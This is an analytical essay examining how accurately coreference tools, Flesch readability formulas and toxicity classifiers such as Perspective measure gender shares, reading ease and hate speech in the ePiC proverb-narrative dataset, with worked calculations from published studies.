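An auditor who counts mentions needs to know the separate shares of male and female mentions that get the right label. Bourgois and Poibeau measured this on 31 works of French fiction. They hand-labelled the gender of 61,852 mentions of 804 characters, leaving out plural mentions and characters mentioned only once. They compared three versions of their method.

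| Method | Male precision | Male recall | Female precision | Female recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules for gendered words | 99.8% | 37.0% | 98.9% | 46.7% |
| Rules and first names | 99.8% | 38.4% | 98.8% | 47.4% |
| Rules, first names and coreference | 95.4% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 93.4% |

Rules alone almost never give a wrong gender, but they miss more than half the mentions. Coreference recovers most of these, because a single "Madame" can determine the gender of hundreds of mentions. It also lowers precision, because a grouping mistake gives the wrong gender to every mention it affects.

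The rules also miss a larger fraction of male mentions than of female ones, which biases the gender share. Suppose a text has 600 male and 400 female mentions. With these recall figures, the rules would find 222 of the male mentions and 187 of the female ones, so a true split of 60:40 would look like 54:46.

With coreference, recall is nearly equal for the two genders, so the difference in recall alone would leave the male share at just under 60%. Wrong labels can lower it further. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 600 male and 400 female mentions, and that the tool labels 93% of each gender's mentions correctly and gives the other 7% the opposite gender. It would then report 586 male mentions, 28 of them really female, and 414 female mentions, 42 of them really male. The male share would be 59%, and precision would be 95% for male labels and 90% for female ones, close to the published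 figures.

On a text with 900 male and 100 female mentions, the same tool would label 156 mentions female, but 63 of them would be male, so its precision for female labels would drop to 60%. The reported male share would be 84% instead of 90%. Precision measured on one collection therefore does not apply to another with a different mix of men and women. When a tool mislabels the same proportion of male and female mentions, its errors move the reported share towards 50%, and the shift is larger in texts with a more uneven mix.

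English texts would give different figures from French ones. French marks gender in more places. *Une vieille voisine* shows three times that the neighbour is a woman, while "an old neighbour" does not show it at all, so rules alone would miss such nouns in English. But "his" and "her" show the owner's gender, while the French *son* and *sa* agree with the thing owned. Bourgois and Poibeau had also trained their software on similar fiction, so an off-the-shelf tool may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of text.

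### Longer texts

Grouping mentions by character gets harder as texts get longer, because there are more characters to confuse and a name may return after a long absence. Bourgois and Poibeau used the standard coreference score, an average of three versions of F1. The score was 73 for extracts of about 2,100 tokens (roughly, words), 68 at about 3,600 and 59 for three complete novels. Most of the decline occurred at the shorter lengths, and texts of 37,000 and 76,000 tokens had almost the same score. Two people who marked the same passages agreed at a level of 86.

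The gender labels were much less affected. The F1 for gender was 93 for male mentions and 92 for female ones, in works that averaged 18,000 tokens. This is probably because many grouping mistakes are the harmless kinds in the first table, such as splitting one man into two characters. A poor coreference score is therefore a good reason to distrust a count of characters, but only weak evidence that a share of mentions is wrong.

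Length should not be a concern for ePiC, whose narratives average 64 tokens.

### Language models as coreference tools

An auditor can also ask a general language model whom a pronoun refers to. For *CORRECT-DETECT* (2025), Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues gave two models 962 sentences for which most readers would prefer one answer, such as "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question". The models chose from five options, from "definitely" the first person to "definitely" the second, with "mostly ambiguous" in the middle.

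| | Female pronouns and names | Male pronouns and names |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 49.14% | 52.86% |
| GPT-4o | 34.89% | 52.31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.34% | 47.90% |

People scored about the same on both sets of sentences, so the female sentences were not much harder to understand. The models' low scores partly reflect strict marking, under which "probably Matthew" counted as wrong when the answer was Matthew. GPT-4o scored 79.5% overall when "probably" answers were accepted, and 87.7% when the researchers asked the question without listing options. Shore and colleagues break down the scores by gender only for the strict marking, so some of the gender gap may reflect a difference in how confidently the models answered.

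The gap would not carry over directly to a gender share, because the two people a pronoun might refer to always had the same gender in the test. A model that confuses Matthew with Joshua, for example, still counts a male mention.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so current models may do better. Shore and colleagues also tested o3, a 2025 model that reasons before it answers, but did not separate its results by gender. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) examines calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, in several small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-J-6B. Most of them were worse calibrated for female pronouns. If an auditor keeps only the answers above a set confidence level, that cut-off may therefore remove correct answers about women or let through wrong ones.

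### Two audits that checked their tools

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, studied which pronouns language models chose for a talking animal when the prompt left its gender open. They collected 23,800 very short stories written by the models and used FastCoref, an off-the-shelf coreference tool, to find the pronouns that referred to the animal, because a story about a bear may also use pronouns for a farmer.

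They then labelled 200 of the stories by hand, 50 in each of four categories, and compared these labels with FastCoref's. The average F1 was 0.95. FastCoref made no mistakes for masculine animals, but its precision for feminine ones was only 0.80. The published scores are consistent with the researchers having drawn 50 stories from each of FastCoref's own labels, with 10 of the 50 "feminine" stories having no gendered pronoun for the animal.

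This weakness is in the category that matters most to the study. Finkley and colleagues report feminine animals in 513 stories, or 2.2%. If one in five of those labels is wrong, the true number is about 410, or 1.7%, which would slightly strengthen their conclusion that feminine animals are nearly absent. Readers need separate scores for each category to work this out.

Wang (2026), in *From Gentlemen to Frontiermen*, used a simpler check on 150 English-language novels published between 1771 and 1930. Wang divided them into passages of about 500 words and kept the 63% in which BookNLP, a coreference tool for fiction, found more male than female mentions. Since such tools may be less accurate on old-fashioned prose, the selection might have been less reliable for the earliest novels. Wang therefore counted the third-person pronouns in the selected passages, which requires no coreference. Between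 75% and 77% were masculine in every period.

If the tool had been choosing passages almost at random in the older novels, the pronouns in those passages would have been more evenly mixed, so the check is good evidence against that failure. It is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because nobody labelled any passages by hand and many of the mentions that BookNLP counts are themselves pronouns. It also covers only the passages that Wang kept, so it would not detect passages about men that the tool had wrongly set aside.

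### How much error could the 61% contain?

Ghosh and Srivastava describe their tool as "an off-the-shelf neural coreference pipeline". They do not name it, explain how it assigned genders, or report a check against human labels. Its error rates on ePiC are therefore unknown, but one can calculate how large they would have to be to change the conclusion.

If the narratives had equal numbers of male and female mentions, the pipeline would report 61% male only if its errors were very lopsided. For example, it would have to find female mentions only 64% as often as male ones, or label 22% of female mentions male and no male mentions female. The next table applies some error rates from other studies to ePiC. These rates come from different tools, tasks and languages, so the results indicate how sensitive the 61% figure is to errors and are not estimates of the true share.

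| Assumption about the pipeline | True male share if it reports 61% |
|---|---:|
| It finds female mentions 67% as often as male ones, the ratio of GPT-4o's strict scores in Shore and colleagues | 51% |
| It finds female mentions 89% as often as male ones, the ratio of the best tool's scores in Webster and colleagues | 58% |
| It gives 7% of each gender's mentions the other gender | 63% |
| It has the same recall as the French rules without coreference in Bourgois and Poibeau | 66% |

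The first two assumptions are pessimistic because they treat every wrongly linked pronoun as a lost mention. In short narratives full of "he" and "she", most mentions keep their gender even when the links are wrong. The narratives therefore probably contain more male mentions than female ones, but there is no good reason to prefer 61% to 58% or 63%.

Errors can distort the figures for whole narratives more easily. About a quarter of the narratives had equal numbers of male and female mentions. If a tied narrative contains any gendered mentions, missing or mislabelling just one would give it a majority. The 2,500 narratives are public, so anyone could count their masculine and feminine pronouns, as Wang did for the novels, and see whether the result is also close to 61%.

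## What does a readability formula measure?

A readability formula is much simpler than a coreference pipeline, and anyone can check it by hand. Most doubts about ePiC's average reading ease of 66.5 are therefore about how well counts of words, sentences and syllables reflect reading difficulty.

### Two formulas from the same counts

Rudolf Flesch, an advocate of plain English, published the reading ease formula in 1948:

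Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. The ePiC narrative about the woman whose fiancé keeps putting off the wedding has 52 words, two sentences and 73 syllables, which gives 26 words per sentence and 1.40 syllables per word. Its score is therefore 206.8 − 26.4 − 118.8, or about 62. The first sentence has 40 words, most of them short and common. Putting a full stop before the "but" in the middle of it would raise the score to 70 without changing a word. Shuffling the words within each of the original sentences would leave the score at 62.

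The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses the same two averages to estimate an American school grade, so higher numbers mean harder text:

Grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The reading ease and grade level formulas can disagree about which of two texts is harder, because sentence length counts for more in the grade level formula. Suppose one text averages 10 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word, and another averages 20 and 1.45. The second text is slightly easier by reading ease (64 versus 61) but two grades harder by grade level (9.3 versus 7.2).

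### Where the weights come from

Flesch derived his weights from children's results on the McCall-Crabbs lessons, a set of short school passages followed by questions. The difficulty of a passage was the average grade of the children who got 75% of its questions right. Flesch used regression to find the weights that brought his formula's output as close as possible to these difficulty values.

*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Flesch's view that children's grades were "not the best criterion for general readability". He wrote that he would have preferred data on how easily adults read the passages, but nobody had any.

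The grade formula comes from the US Navy, which wanted training manuals that its recruits could understand. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted personnel, most of them recent high-school graduates. Each person first took a standard reading test, which gave them a reading grade. They then read nine of 18 passages from Navy manuals, on subjects such as washing clothes in sea water and when to salute. Every fifth word was missing, and readers had to fill in the exact word (a cloze test). A passage counted as tenth-grade, for example, if half of the people who read at a tenth-grade level filled in at least 35% of the blanks correctly. The researchers then used regression to predict the 18 passages' grades from sentence length and syllables.

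The resulting formula fits those passages only loosely. Its grades correlate with the readers' grades at about 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, and are off by an average of 2.1 grades. The passage on saluting was at grade 5.8 based on the readers' results, but the formula gave 9.3. Kincaid and colleagues write that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade, but theirs was that close on only five of the 18 passages. It would probably do worse on texts that weren't used to set its weights.

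The Navy study also showed that a passage's grade level depends on who is reading it. The older formulas put the passages at about twelfth grade on average, while the recruits' results put them at grade 10.9. Kincaid and colleagues had expected the lower figure because Navy personnel already know much of the vocabulary in Navy manuals.

### From scores to school grades

Flesch provided a table for converting reading ease scores to grade levels. *How to use Flesch-Kincaid, Gunning Fog indexes* (2019), a guide by the writing consultancy Wylie Communications, reprints the version from his 1949 book.

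| Reading ease | Description | Typical words per sentence | Typical syllables per word | School grade |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 90–100 | Very easy | 8 or fewer | 1.23 or fewer | 4th |
| 80–90 | Easy | 11 | 1.31 | 5th |
| 70–80 | Fairly easy | 14 | 1.39 | 6th |
| 60–70 | Standard | 17 | 1.47 | 7th or 8th |
| 50–60 | Fairly hard | 21 | 1.55 | Some high school |
| 30–50 | Hard | 25 | 1.67 | High school or some college |
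| 0–30 | Very hard | 29 or more | 1.92 or more | College |

A later version of Flesch's table, now common online, is one grade higher at the easy end. It gives fifth grade for scores of 90 to 100, and eighth or ninth grade for 60 to 70. Ghosh and Srivastava equate ePiC's average of 66.5 with eighth or ninth grade, which matches the later table. In Flesch's own table, that score corresponds to seventh or eighth grade.

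Their conversion of the highest score, 112.1, to third grade matches neither table, since both stop at 100 and neither goes below fourth grade. The Flesch-Kincaid formula doesn't give third grade either, because a text that scores 112.1 has such short words and sentences that its Flesch-Kincaid grade can be at most 0.1. It is safest to say only that the narrative's score is above the range for which Flesch gave grades.

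### The hardest story in ePiC

The formula is simple enough to work backwards from a score. ePiC's narratives average 64.27 tokens and 4.26 sentences, or about 15 words per sentence, so an average score of 66.5 implies about 1.48 syllables per word. (If the tokens include punctuation marks, there are fewer words per sentence and the syllable average is closer to 1.5.) Both the sentence length and the syllables per word are close to the "standard" row of Flesch's table.

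The same method casts doubt on the lowest score, -41.5. A narrative with 15-word sentences would need an average of 2.75 syllables per word to score that low. Even at 1.92 syllables per word, Flesch's figure for very hard writing, its sentences would have to average 85 words, and nobody asked the workers for anything like this.

A more ordinary explanation is missing full stops. If a writer used none in a 121-word narrative with ePiC's average of 1.48 syllables per word, the software would treat it as one sentence, and its score would be 206.8 − 122.8 − 125.2, or about -41. Divided into eight sentences, the same words would score 66, almost exactly the average for the dataset, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade would fall from 49 to about 8.

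This is only an illustration, because Ghosh and Srivastava do not print the narrative that scored -41.5. It may really contain a very long sentence. Either way, the score almost certainly reflects where the full stops are, and reading the narrative would settle the question.

Correcting one such text's score from -41 to 66 would raise the mean of 2,500 narratives by only 0.04. The error matters more for the range, which Ghosh and Srivastava cite as evidence of a considerable spread in the complexity of the language, because a range depends only on the two most extreme texts. The 5th and 95th percentiles would be much better evidence of a spread.

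### Short texts and sloppy punctuation

Short texts in the same style can get very different scores. In the narrative about the fiancé, the number of syllables per word has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.8. If a writer drew 64 words at random from a similar vocabulary, the average would have a standard error of 0.8/√64, or 0.1. The formula multiplies this average by 84.6, so the standard error in the reading ease score would be more than 8 points. Two stories in the same style could easily differ by 10 points, the width of most bands in Flesch's table. For a text a hundred times as long, the standard error would be less than 1 point. These figures are only a rough guide because real writers don't pick words at random.

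The proverb "Prevention is better than cure" has five words and eight syllables, and scores 66.4. If a program counted the silent "e" in "cure" as a syllable, the score would drop to 49.5, two bands lower. In a narrative of 64 words, one extra syllable would lower the score by only 1.3 points. But a longer text doesn't reduce the error if the program makes the same kind of mistake throughout. Adding a false syllable to one word in twenty lowers the score by about 4 points at any length.

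Programs count syllables with spelling rules, pronunciation dictionaries, or both, and two programs can give different counts without either being wrong. "Eventually" has five syllables in careful speech and often four in conversation, and the shorter count would raise the fiancé narrative's score from 62 to 63. Differences in how programs split text into sentences change the score more. One program may end a sentence at the full stop in "Dr." or at a line break, and another may not. Reporting only "Flesch reading ease" therefore does not fully specify the calculation. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) used the software package textstat, while *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) used py-readability-metrics. Ghosh and Srivastava name the formula they used to check readability but not the software.

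Informal writing combines all these problems. *The Lou Dataset* (Waldis, Birrer and colleagues, 2024) uses three collections of German texts to study gender-fair language. One of them, GermEval-2021, consists of social media comments. Their mean Flesch score of 59.9 looks unremarkable, but the standard deviation is 103.9, which is larger than the whole range of Flesch's table.

A standard deviation that large requires some very low scores. If every word has at least one syllable, no text can score above about 121, so no comment can be more than 61 points above the mean. For the standard deviation to reach 103.9, at least one comment must therefore have scored -116 or lower. The one-word comment *Unverständlich!* ("Incomprehensible!") has four syllables and scores -133. A 200-word rant without a full stop would also score that low.

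Shortness alone does not explain the spread. The texts in X-Stance, another of the collections, take positions on political topics and are shorter on average (24.5 tokens against 30.6), yet their scores have a standard deviation of only 9.6. The GermEval scores probably vary more because the comments differ far more in length and, as Waldis and colleagues note, their grammar is less consistent. The mean of 59.9 describes these comments poorly. A median would be better, because a few scores below -100 hardly affect it.

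### Other languages

The weights in Flesch's formula describe how sentence length and syllables relate to difficulty in English. German writes many compounds as single words, so a word of four or five syllables can be quite ordinary. Toni Amstad's German version of the formula, from 1978, allows for this:

Reading ease = 180 − (words per sentence) − 58.5 × (syllables per word)

For a German text with 15 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word, Amstad's version gives 66 ("standard") and Flesch's gives 48 ("hard"). Waldis and colleagues cite Flesch's original article. If they also used its weights, Flesch's table can't be used to interpret their scores, but the scores could still be used to compare one German text with another.

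Refitting a formula properly for a new language means repeating what Flesch or the Navy did, with passages in that language and readers who speak it, not just translating the table of grades. The features the formula counts may also need to change. Cardon and Doğruöz cite a 2025 comparison of 18 readability features in English and German, in which the features based on simple counts and on grammar depended strongly on the language.

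### Do the scores match readers' judgements?

Researchers usually test a formula by checking whether it ranks texts in the same order as people do. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) did this for five English datasets. The largest set of human judgements comes from CLEAR, a corpus of about 4,700 excerpts from literary and informational texts. Its creators showed 1,100 people two excerpts at a time and used their comparisons, about 111,000 in total, to calculate a score for each excerpt. Belem and colleagues used 1,000 of the excerpts.

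Cachola and colleagues used a much smaller collection, in which readers had rated 60 summaries of scientific papers for reading ease from 1 to 5. Both groups report Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table leaves out minus signs that only reflect the direction of a scale.

| Measure | 60 science summaries (Cachola and colleagues) | 1,000 CLEAR excerpts (Belem and colleagues) |
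|---|---:|---:|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Flesch reading ease | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, a language model | 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.59 |

Coleman-Liau uses letters per word instead of syllables, and Dale-Chall uses the share of words missing from a list of familiar ones. Flesch reading ease had a tau of 0.37, which means it puts about 68% of pairs of CLEAR excerpts in the same order as people do. The number of difficult words in an excerpt, used alone, had a slightly higher tau of 0.40. Random ordering would get 50% of pairs right, and the language model's best result corresponds to about 80%.

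The lower figures for the summaries are less certain. With 60 texts, the ordinary correlation of 0.29 that Cachola and colleagues report for Flesch reading ease is compatible with anything from about 0.04 to 0.51. The summaries are also all about science, which leaves less variation in difficulty to detect. One explains a new test for "acute respiratory distress syndrome". Readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5, but most of the formulas put it at college level or higher. The summary explains that the syndrome is "a very serious lung disease" and gives the reason for the research, but doing so doesn't make its words or sentences shorter.

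Formulas do even worse on single sentences. Cardon and Doğruöz tested eight formulas and 1,066 other measures of vocabulary, grammar and coherence on 600 simplified sentences that crowdworkers had rated for simplicity. None correlated with the ratings more strongly than 0.22, and no formula was among the ten strongest measures.

Some evidence supports the formulas. *Context-Aware Document Simplification* (2023), which presents a system for simplifying whole documents, uses the Flesch-Kincaid grade to assess its output and cites an earlier study in which that formula had the highest correlation with human judgements. But even the formula that correlates best can be easy to manipulate. Kincaid and colleagues had already observed that a writer can improve a score by cutting sentences in two. Cachola and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tanprasert and Kauchak which showed that edits can improve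 the scores of simplified texts without making them much more readable.

Part of the disagreement comes from what people mean by readable. Belem and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for judging 90 explanations suitable for elementary school, high school or graduate readers. Wording was the most common reason, and a formula captures some of that through word length. But people also considered whether an explanation used analogies and when in their education someone would learn about the topic. Readability formulas leave such things out by design. *Human Factors and Behavioral Science*, a study of technical documents and their readers, describes them as predicting difficulty that comes from writing style, not from content, organisation or format. In terms of construct validity, the formulas cover only part of readability.

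### Asking a language model instead

An auditor can also ask a language model to rate how hard a text is. Cachola and colleagues gave five open models the same 1-to-5 scale that readers had used and told them not to apply Flesch-Kincaid or any other formula. The models' ratings correlated with the readers' ratings at 0.45 to 0.56, compared with 0.37 for the best formula. In Belem and colleagues' tests, three ways of prompting Llama 3.3 70B took the top three places on average across the five datasets.

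Those results concern opinions about texts, but Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested whether the ratings also predict how easily people read. They used 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, each in its original form and a version simplified by language teachers. While 638 adults read the paragraphs, a camera recorded how long they looked at each word, which words they skipped and how often they looked back. The simplified versions were easier to read. Native speakers spent 12 milliseconds less per word, and people who had learned English as a second language spent 32 milliseconds less.

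The researchers then checked whether the paragraphs whose scores improved most were also those that became easiest to read. For the formulas, the correlations were generally low and often indistinguishable from zero. The same was true of two commercial systems used in American education and of six language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Average word length did at least as well as the best of these methods in most comparisons. The best predictor overall was surprisal, which measures how improbable each word is, given the words before it. Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated it with Pythia 70M, a tiny language model, and found that it predicted how easily people read better than the grades that far larger models gave when asked.

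Comparing two versions of the same paragraph is a demanding test because the topic stays the same. When Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared paragraphs on different topics, most of the methods did better, especially the traditional formulas. This suggests that the formulas succeed partly because of differences in topic. Articles on difficult subjects tend to contain long words, so a formula can rank them correctly without measuring how well they are written. When two datasets cover different subjects, a gap between their scores may therefore not reflect a difference in style.

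Language models also cost more to run than a formula, and their ratings can bunch together. On one set of school science texts, 81% of Llama's scores on a scale of 0 to 100 took one of three values. Belem and colleagues also found that this way of prompting gave worse scores to texts containing numbers and names, such as "The Barber of Seville". An auditor who wants to know how readers would judge a dataset is still better off with a language model than with a formula, provided that people rate a sample of the texts as a check.

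### What the formulas are good for

A readability formula takes very little computation, and the same program always gives the same text the same score. Scores were less consistent when people calculated them by hand. Kincaid and colleagues cite a study in which repeated calculations of Flesch scores correlated at only 0.79, partly because the arithmetic was so awkward. Anyone can also trace a formula's score back to its causes, as with ePiC's -41.5. A language model's rating of 2 out of 5 can't be traced back this way, and the model's explanation may not be the real reason for the rating.

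Readability formulas work best for comparing long texts of the same kind. Length reduces random variation in the scores, and texts of the same kind tend to share topics and punctuation habits. According to Wylie Communications, Flesch's work with the Associated Press helped lower the reading level of its front-page stories from sixteenth grade to eleventh. The exact grades are doubtful, but a drop of that size within one type of writing is good evidence that the sentences or words became shorter.

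ePiC's average score of 66.5 suggests that its stories mostly use ordinary words in sentences of moderate length. Random variation in individual scores largely cancels out across the 2,500 narratives, so the average is informative about the collection, though it is a poor guide to any one story. Claiming that an eighth-grader could understand the stories would require evidence from eighth-graders.

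### Easy to read and hard to solve

A readability score does not measure how difficult ePiC is as a test for language models, because the difficulty lies mainly in the task. The proverb "A stitch in time saves nine" has only one-syllable words and scores 116, beyond the easy end of Flesch's table. A reader who knows every word may still not realize that it is advice about dealing with problems early.

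The narrative about the fiancé scores 62, so by Flesch's table a seventh- or eighth-grader could read it. But when Ghosh and Srivastava asked people to choose the matching proverb from five options, many picked "The course of true love never did run smooth" instead of the intended "Jam tomorrow and jam yesterday, but never jam today". The best model they trained in 2021 chose the right proverb out of 250 for only 28.2% of narratives. A newer model might do far better on the same narratives, but their average reading ease would still be 66.5.

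## What do toxicity and hate-speech classifiers measure?

A toxicity classifier's weights come from people's opinions about whether certain texts were abusive, whereas the weights in Flesch's formula came from tests of how well children understood short passages. The classifier may have millions of weights, so nobody can check them by hand as they could with a readability formula. An auditor can still learn a lot about what the classifier measures by finding out which texts people judged, what instructions they had, and how the builders combined their answers.

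### From opinions to scores

The builders of a classifier usually start by collecting texts, often comments from social media, and paying several people to label each one. They combine the answers into a single label, for example by majority vote, and fit a model that predicts the label from the text. One simple model, logistic regression, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text, and turns the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

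Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose every text starts at −3, "idiot" adds 2.5, "you" adds 0.8, and other words add nothing. "You idiot" has a total of 0.3 and scores 0.57. "What an idiot I was" has a total of −0.5 and scores 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the tool flags only the first. It would also flag a story in which a farmer says "you idiot" to his brother, even if the story is about why the insult was wrong.

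Newer classifiers are neural networks, which can take word order into account, but they also learn whatever distinguishes the texts that people labelled abusive. Conversation AI, the research group behind Google's Perspective API, said its toxicity score was based on a text's similarity to comments people had called toxic.

People often disagree about these labels. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020), five trained annotators labelled the same 1,000 tweets using the same one-sentence definition of toxicity. One found 12 toxic tweets and another found 103. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues) surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. *Annotation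 Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) showed that the design of the labelling task also affects the models trained on the labels. A classifier therefore reproduces, imperfectly, how a particular group of people judged particular texts under particular instructions.

The number of texts counted as toxic also depends on the score threshold. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024), a large collection of Chinese web pages, treats texts as toxic only if they score above 0.99, a cut-off its builders chose after examining the scores by hand. Many other audits use 0.5. In small datasets, a modest change in the threshold can greatly change the count. Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the 2017 British general election, received about 3,700 tweets during the campaign. Vidgen and colleagues found that Perspective scored ten of them above 0.7 and two above 0.8.

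### Profanity, offence, toxicity and hate

Profanity, offensive language, toxicity and hate speech are terms for abusive language that differ in meaning, though audits often use them interchangeably. Profanity is the use of taboo words, whatever the speaker's purpose. Offensive language is likely to upset or insult someone, with or without taboo words. Toxicity can be aimed at anyone, and some definitions also refer to its effect on a conversation. Hate speech has to target a group or its members.

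| Invented example | Profanity | Offensive | Toxic | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Damn, I missed the bus." | Yes | Hardly | No | No |
| "You're an idiot." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Nobody here cares what you think." | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| "People of that religion are all thieves." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tool that mostly detects swear words would flag the sentence about the bus and miss the one about thieves. A perfect hate-speech classifier would flag only the last sentence, so a dataset could pass a hate-speech check and still be full of personal insults.

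Ghosh and Srivastava blur this distinction when they report no "hate or toxic speech" in ePiC. Their classifier labels text as hate speech, offensive language or neither, so it has no category for toxicity. They may have meant that it labelled every narrative "neither", or only that it labelled none as hate speech.

### The classifier behind ePiC's result

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues introduced the classifier in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) to separate hate speech from ordinary swearing, which earlier tools had often confused. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members.

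They started with a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, compiled by the website Hatebase. They searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users, whose timelines contained 85.4 million tweets. They then took a random sample of about 25,000 of the tweets that contained a listed term, and paid crowdworkers to put each one in one of the three categories. At least three workers labelled each tweet, and they were told to consider the context and not just the words.

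In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, the majority label was hate speech for 5% of the tweets, offensive for 76% and neither for about 17%. Workers unanimously chose hate speech for only 1.3%. If the researchers had required unanimity, the classifier would have learned a much narrower definition of hate speech.

The classifier is a logistic regression that scores each category and chooses the highest, so an auditor has no threshold to set. Its inputs include words and short phrases, parts of speech, hashtags, tweet length, sentiment, and the two Flesch formulas, calculated with the number of sentences fixed at one. Fixing the number avoids the problem of missing full stops in tweets, but it gives odd results for longer texts. A narrative of ePiC's average length, 64 words, with about 1.48 syllables per word, would have a reading ease of about 16 instead of 66.

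In the published results, the classifier's precision for hate speech is 0.44 and its recall is 0.61. It labels about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones as hate speech. Overall precision is 0.91 and recall is 0.90, but these averages mostly reflect offensive tweets, which make up three quarters of the data.

Out of 1,000 tweets like those in the dataset, about 50 would be hateful, and the classifier would find 31 of them. It would also wrongly apply the hate label to about 38 of the 760 offensive tweets and three of the 166 innocuous ones. So 31 of its 72 hate labels, or 43%, would be correct. Almost all the wrong hate labels would be on offensive tweets because there are so many of them.

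Even these rates may be too favourable. Davidson and colleagues trained the final model on the whole dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. If the published rates come from those labels, every test tweet was also in the training data.

The tweets that the classifier scored as most hateful tended to contain several racist or homophobic slurs, but it sometimes put hateful tweets without slurs or swear words in the "neither" category. One of these said that anyone who wasn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States. The workers tended to label sexist insults as offensive rather than hateful, and the classifier learned to do the same. It would therefore be a poor choice for checking whether ePiC's narratives demean women, a natural question given the dataset's gender skew.

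ePiC's result also suggests that the published error rates don't carry over to stories. If the classifier mislabelled 2% of innocuous narratives, it would have found hate speech in about 50 of the 2,500. It apparently found none. The likely reason is that even the innocuous tweets contained a term from Hatebase, such as "bird" or "charlie", while most ePiC stories probably contain nothing that the classifier associates with hate. But the recall of 0.61 also comes from tweets with listed terms. If a story demeaned a group without using any of those terms, the classifier would probably be less likely to notice.

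Vidgen and colleagues tested the same classifier on 1,000 tweets addressed to candidates in the 2017 election, spread evenly across the range of hate scores. Even among the highest-scoring tweets, the estimated probability that most annotators would judge a tweet hateful never exceeded 40%. A randomly chosen hateful tweet in the sample scored higher than a randomly chosen other tweet 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the classifier is a flawed measure of hate, at least in that setting. Short fictional stories differ from the original data even more than tweets to politicians do.

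### Perspective's two definitions

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017, and at its peak the service processed 500 million requests a day. It scores text for toxicity and for attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 50 of them, researchers used Perspective to measure online discussion, in 61 to evaluate language models, and in 29 to filter training data.

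Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". According to Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, the people who labelled the training data were instead told to count a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave.

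Hartmann and colleagues point out that a comment must be both rude and likely to make someone leave to meet the public definition, but needs to meet only one of these conditions under the instructions. The difference could be large. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 100 are rude, 60 would make someone leave, and 40 meet both conditions. The public definition covers 40 comments, and the instructions cover 120. Affectionate swearing between friends might count under the instructions but not under the public definition.

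The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people spent less time on their social media feeds when toxic posts were removed. The same comment may drive away one reader and keep another reading, so its effect on the discussion depends on the reader as well as the text.

Hartmann and colleagues also criticise how loosely Jigsaw specified the separate attributes. Jigsaw defined each in a sentence and didn't explain how insults or threats relate to toxicity as a whole. Researchers then used the toxicity score to measure other things, including hate speech and political incivility, often without acknowledging the mismatch. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. No threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. The test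 shows that Perspective's toxicity score is a poor measure of incivility, but it doesn't show how well Perspective detects toxicity.

Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Rieder and Skop report that the labels came from at least ten crowdworkers per comment, who rated it on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic" without seeing the conversation it came from. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters, which the published documentation does not mention. A 100-word ePiC narrative has roughly 550 characters, so Perspective would ignore the last few words, where a story may state its moral.

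### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw described the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. But it adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and almost no real collection has that many. If toxic texts are much rarer in the dataset being audited, a given score should correspond to a much lower probability that a reader would perceive the text as toxic.

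Bayes' theorem shows how much lower. Suppose that a score s really is the probability of toxicity in an evenly split dataset, and that the tool works equally well on a new dataset where a share p of the texts is toxic. The odds that a text with score s is toxic are then:

Odds = s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p)

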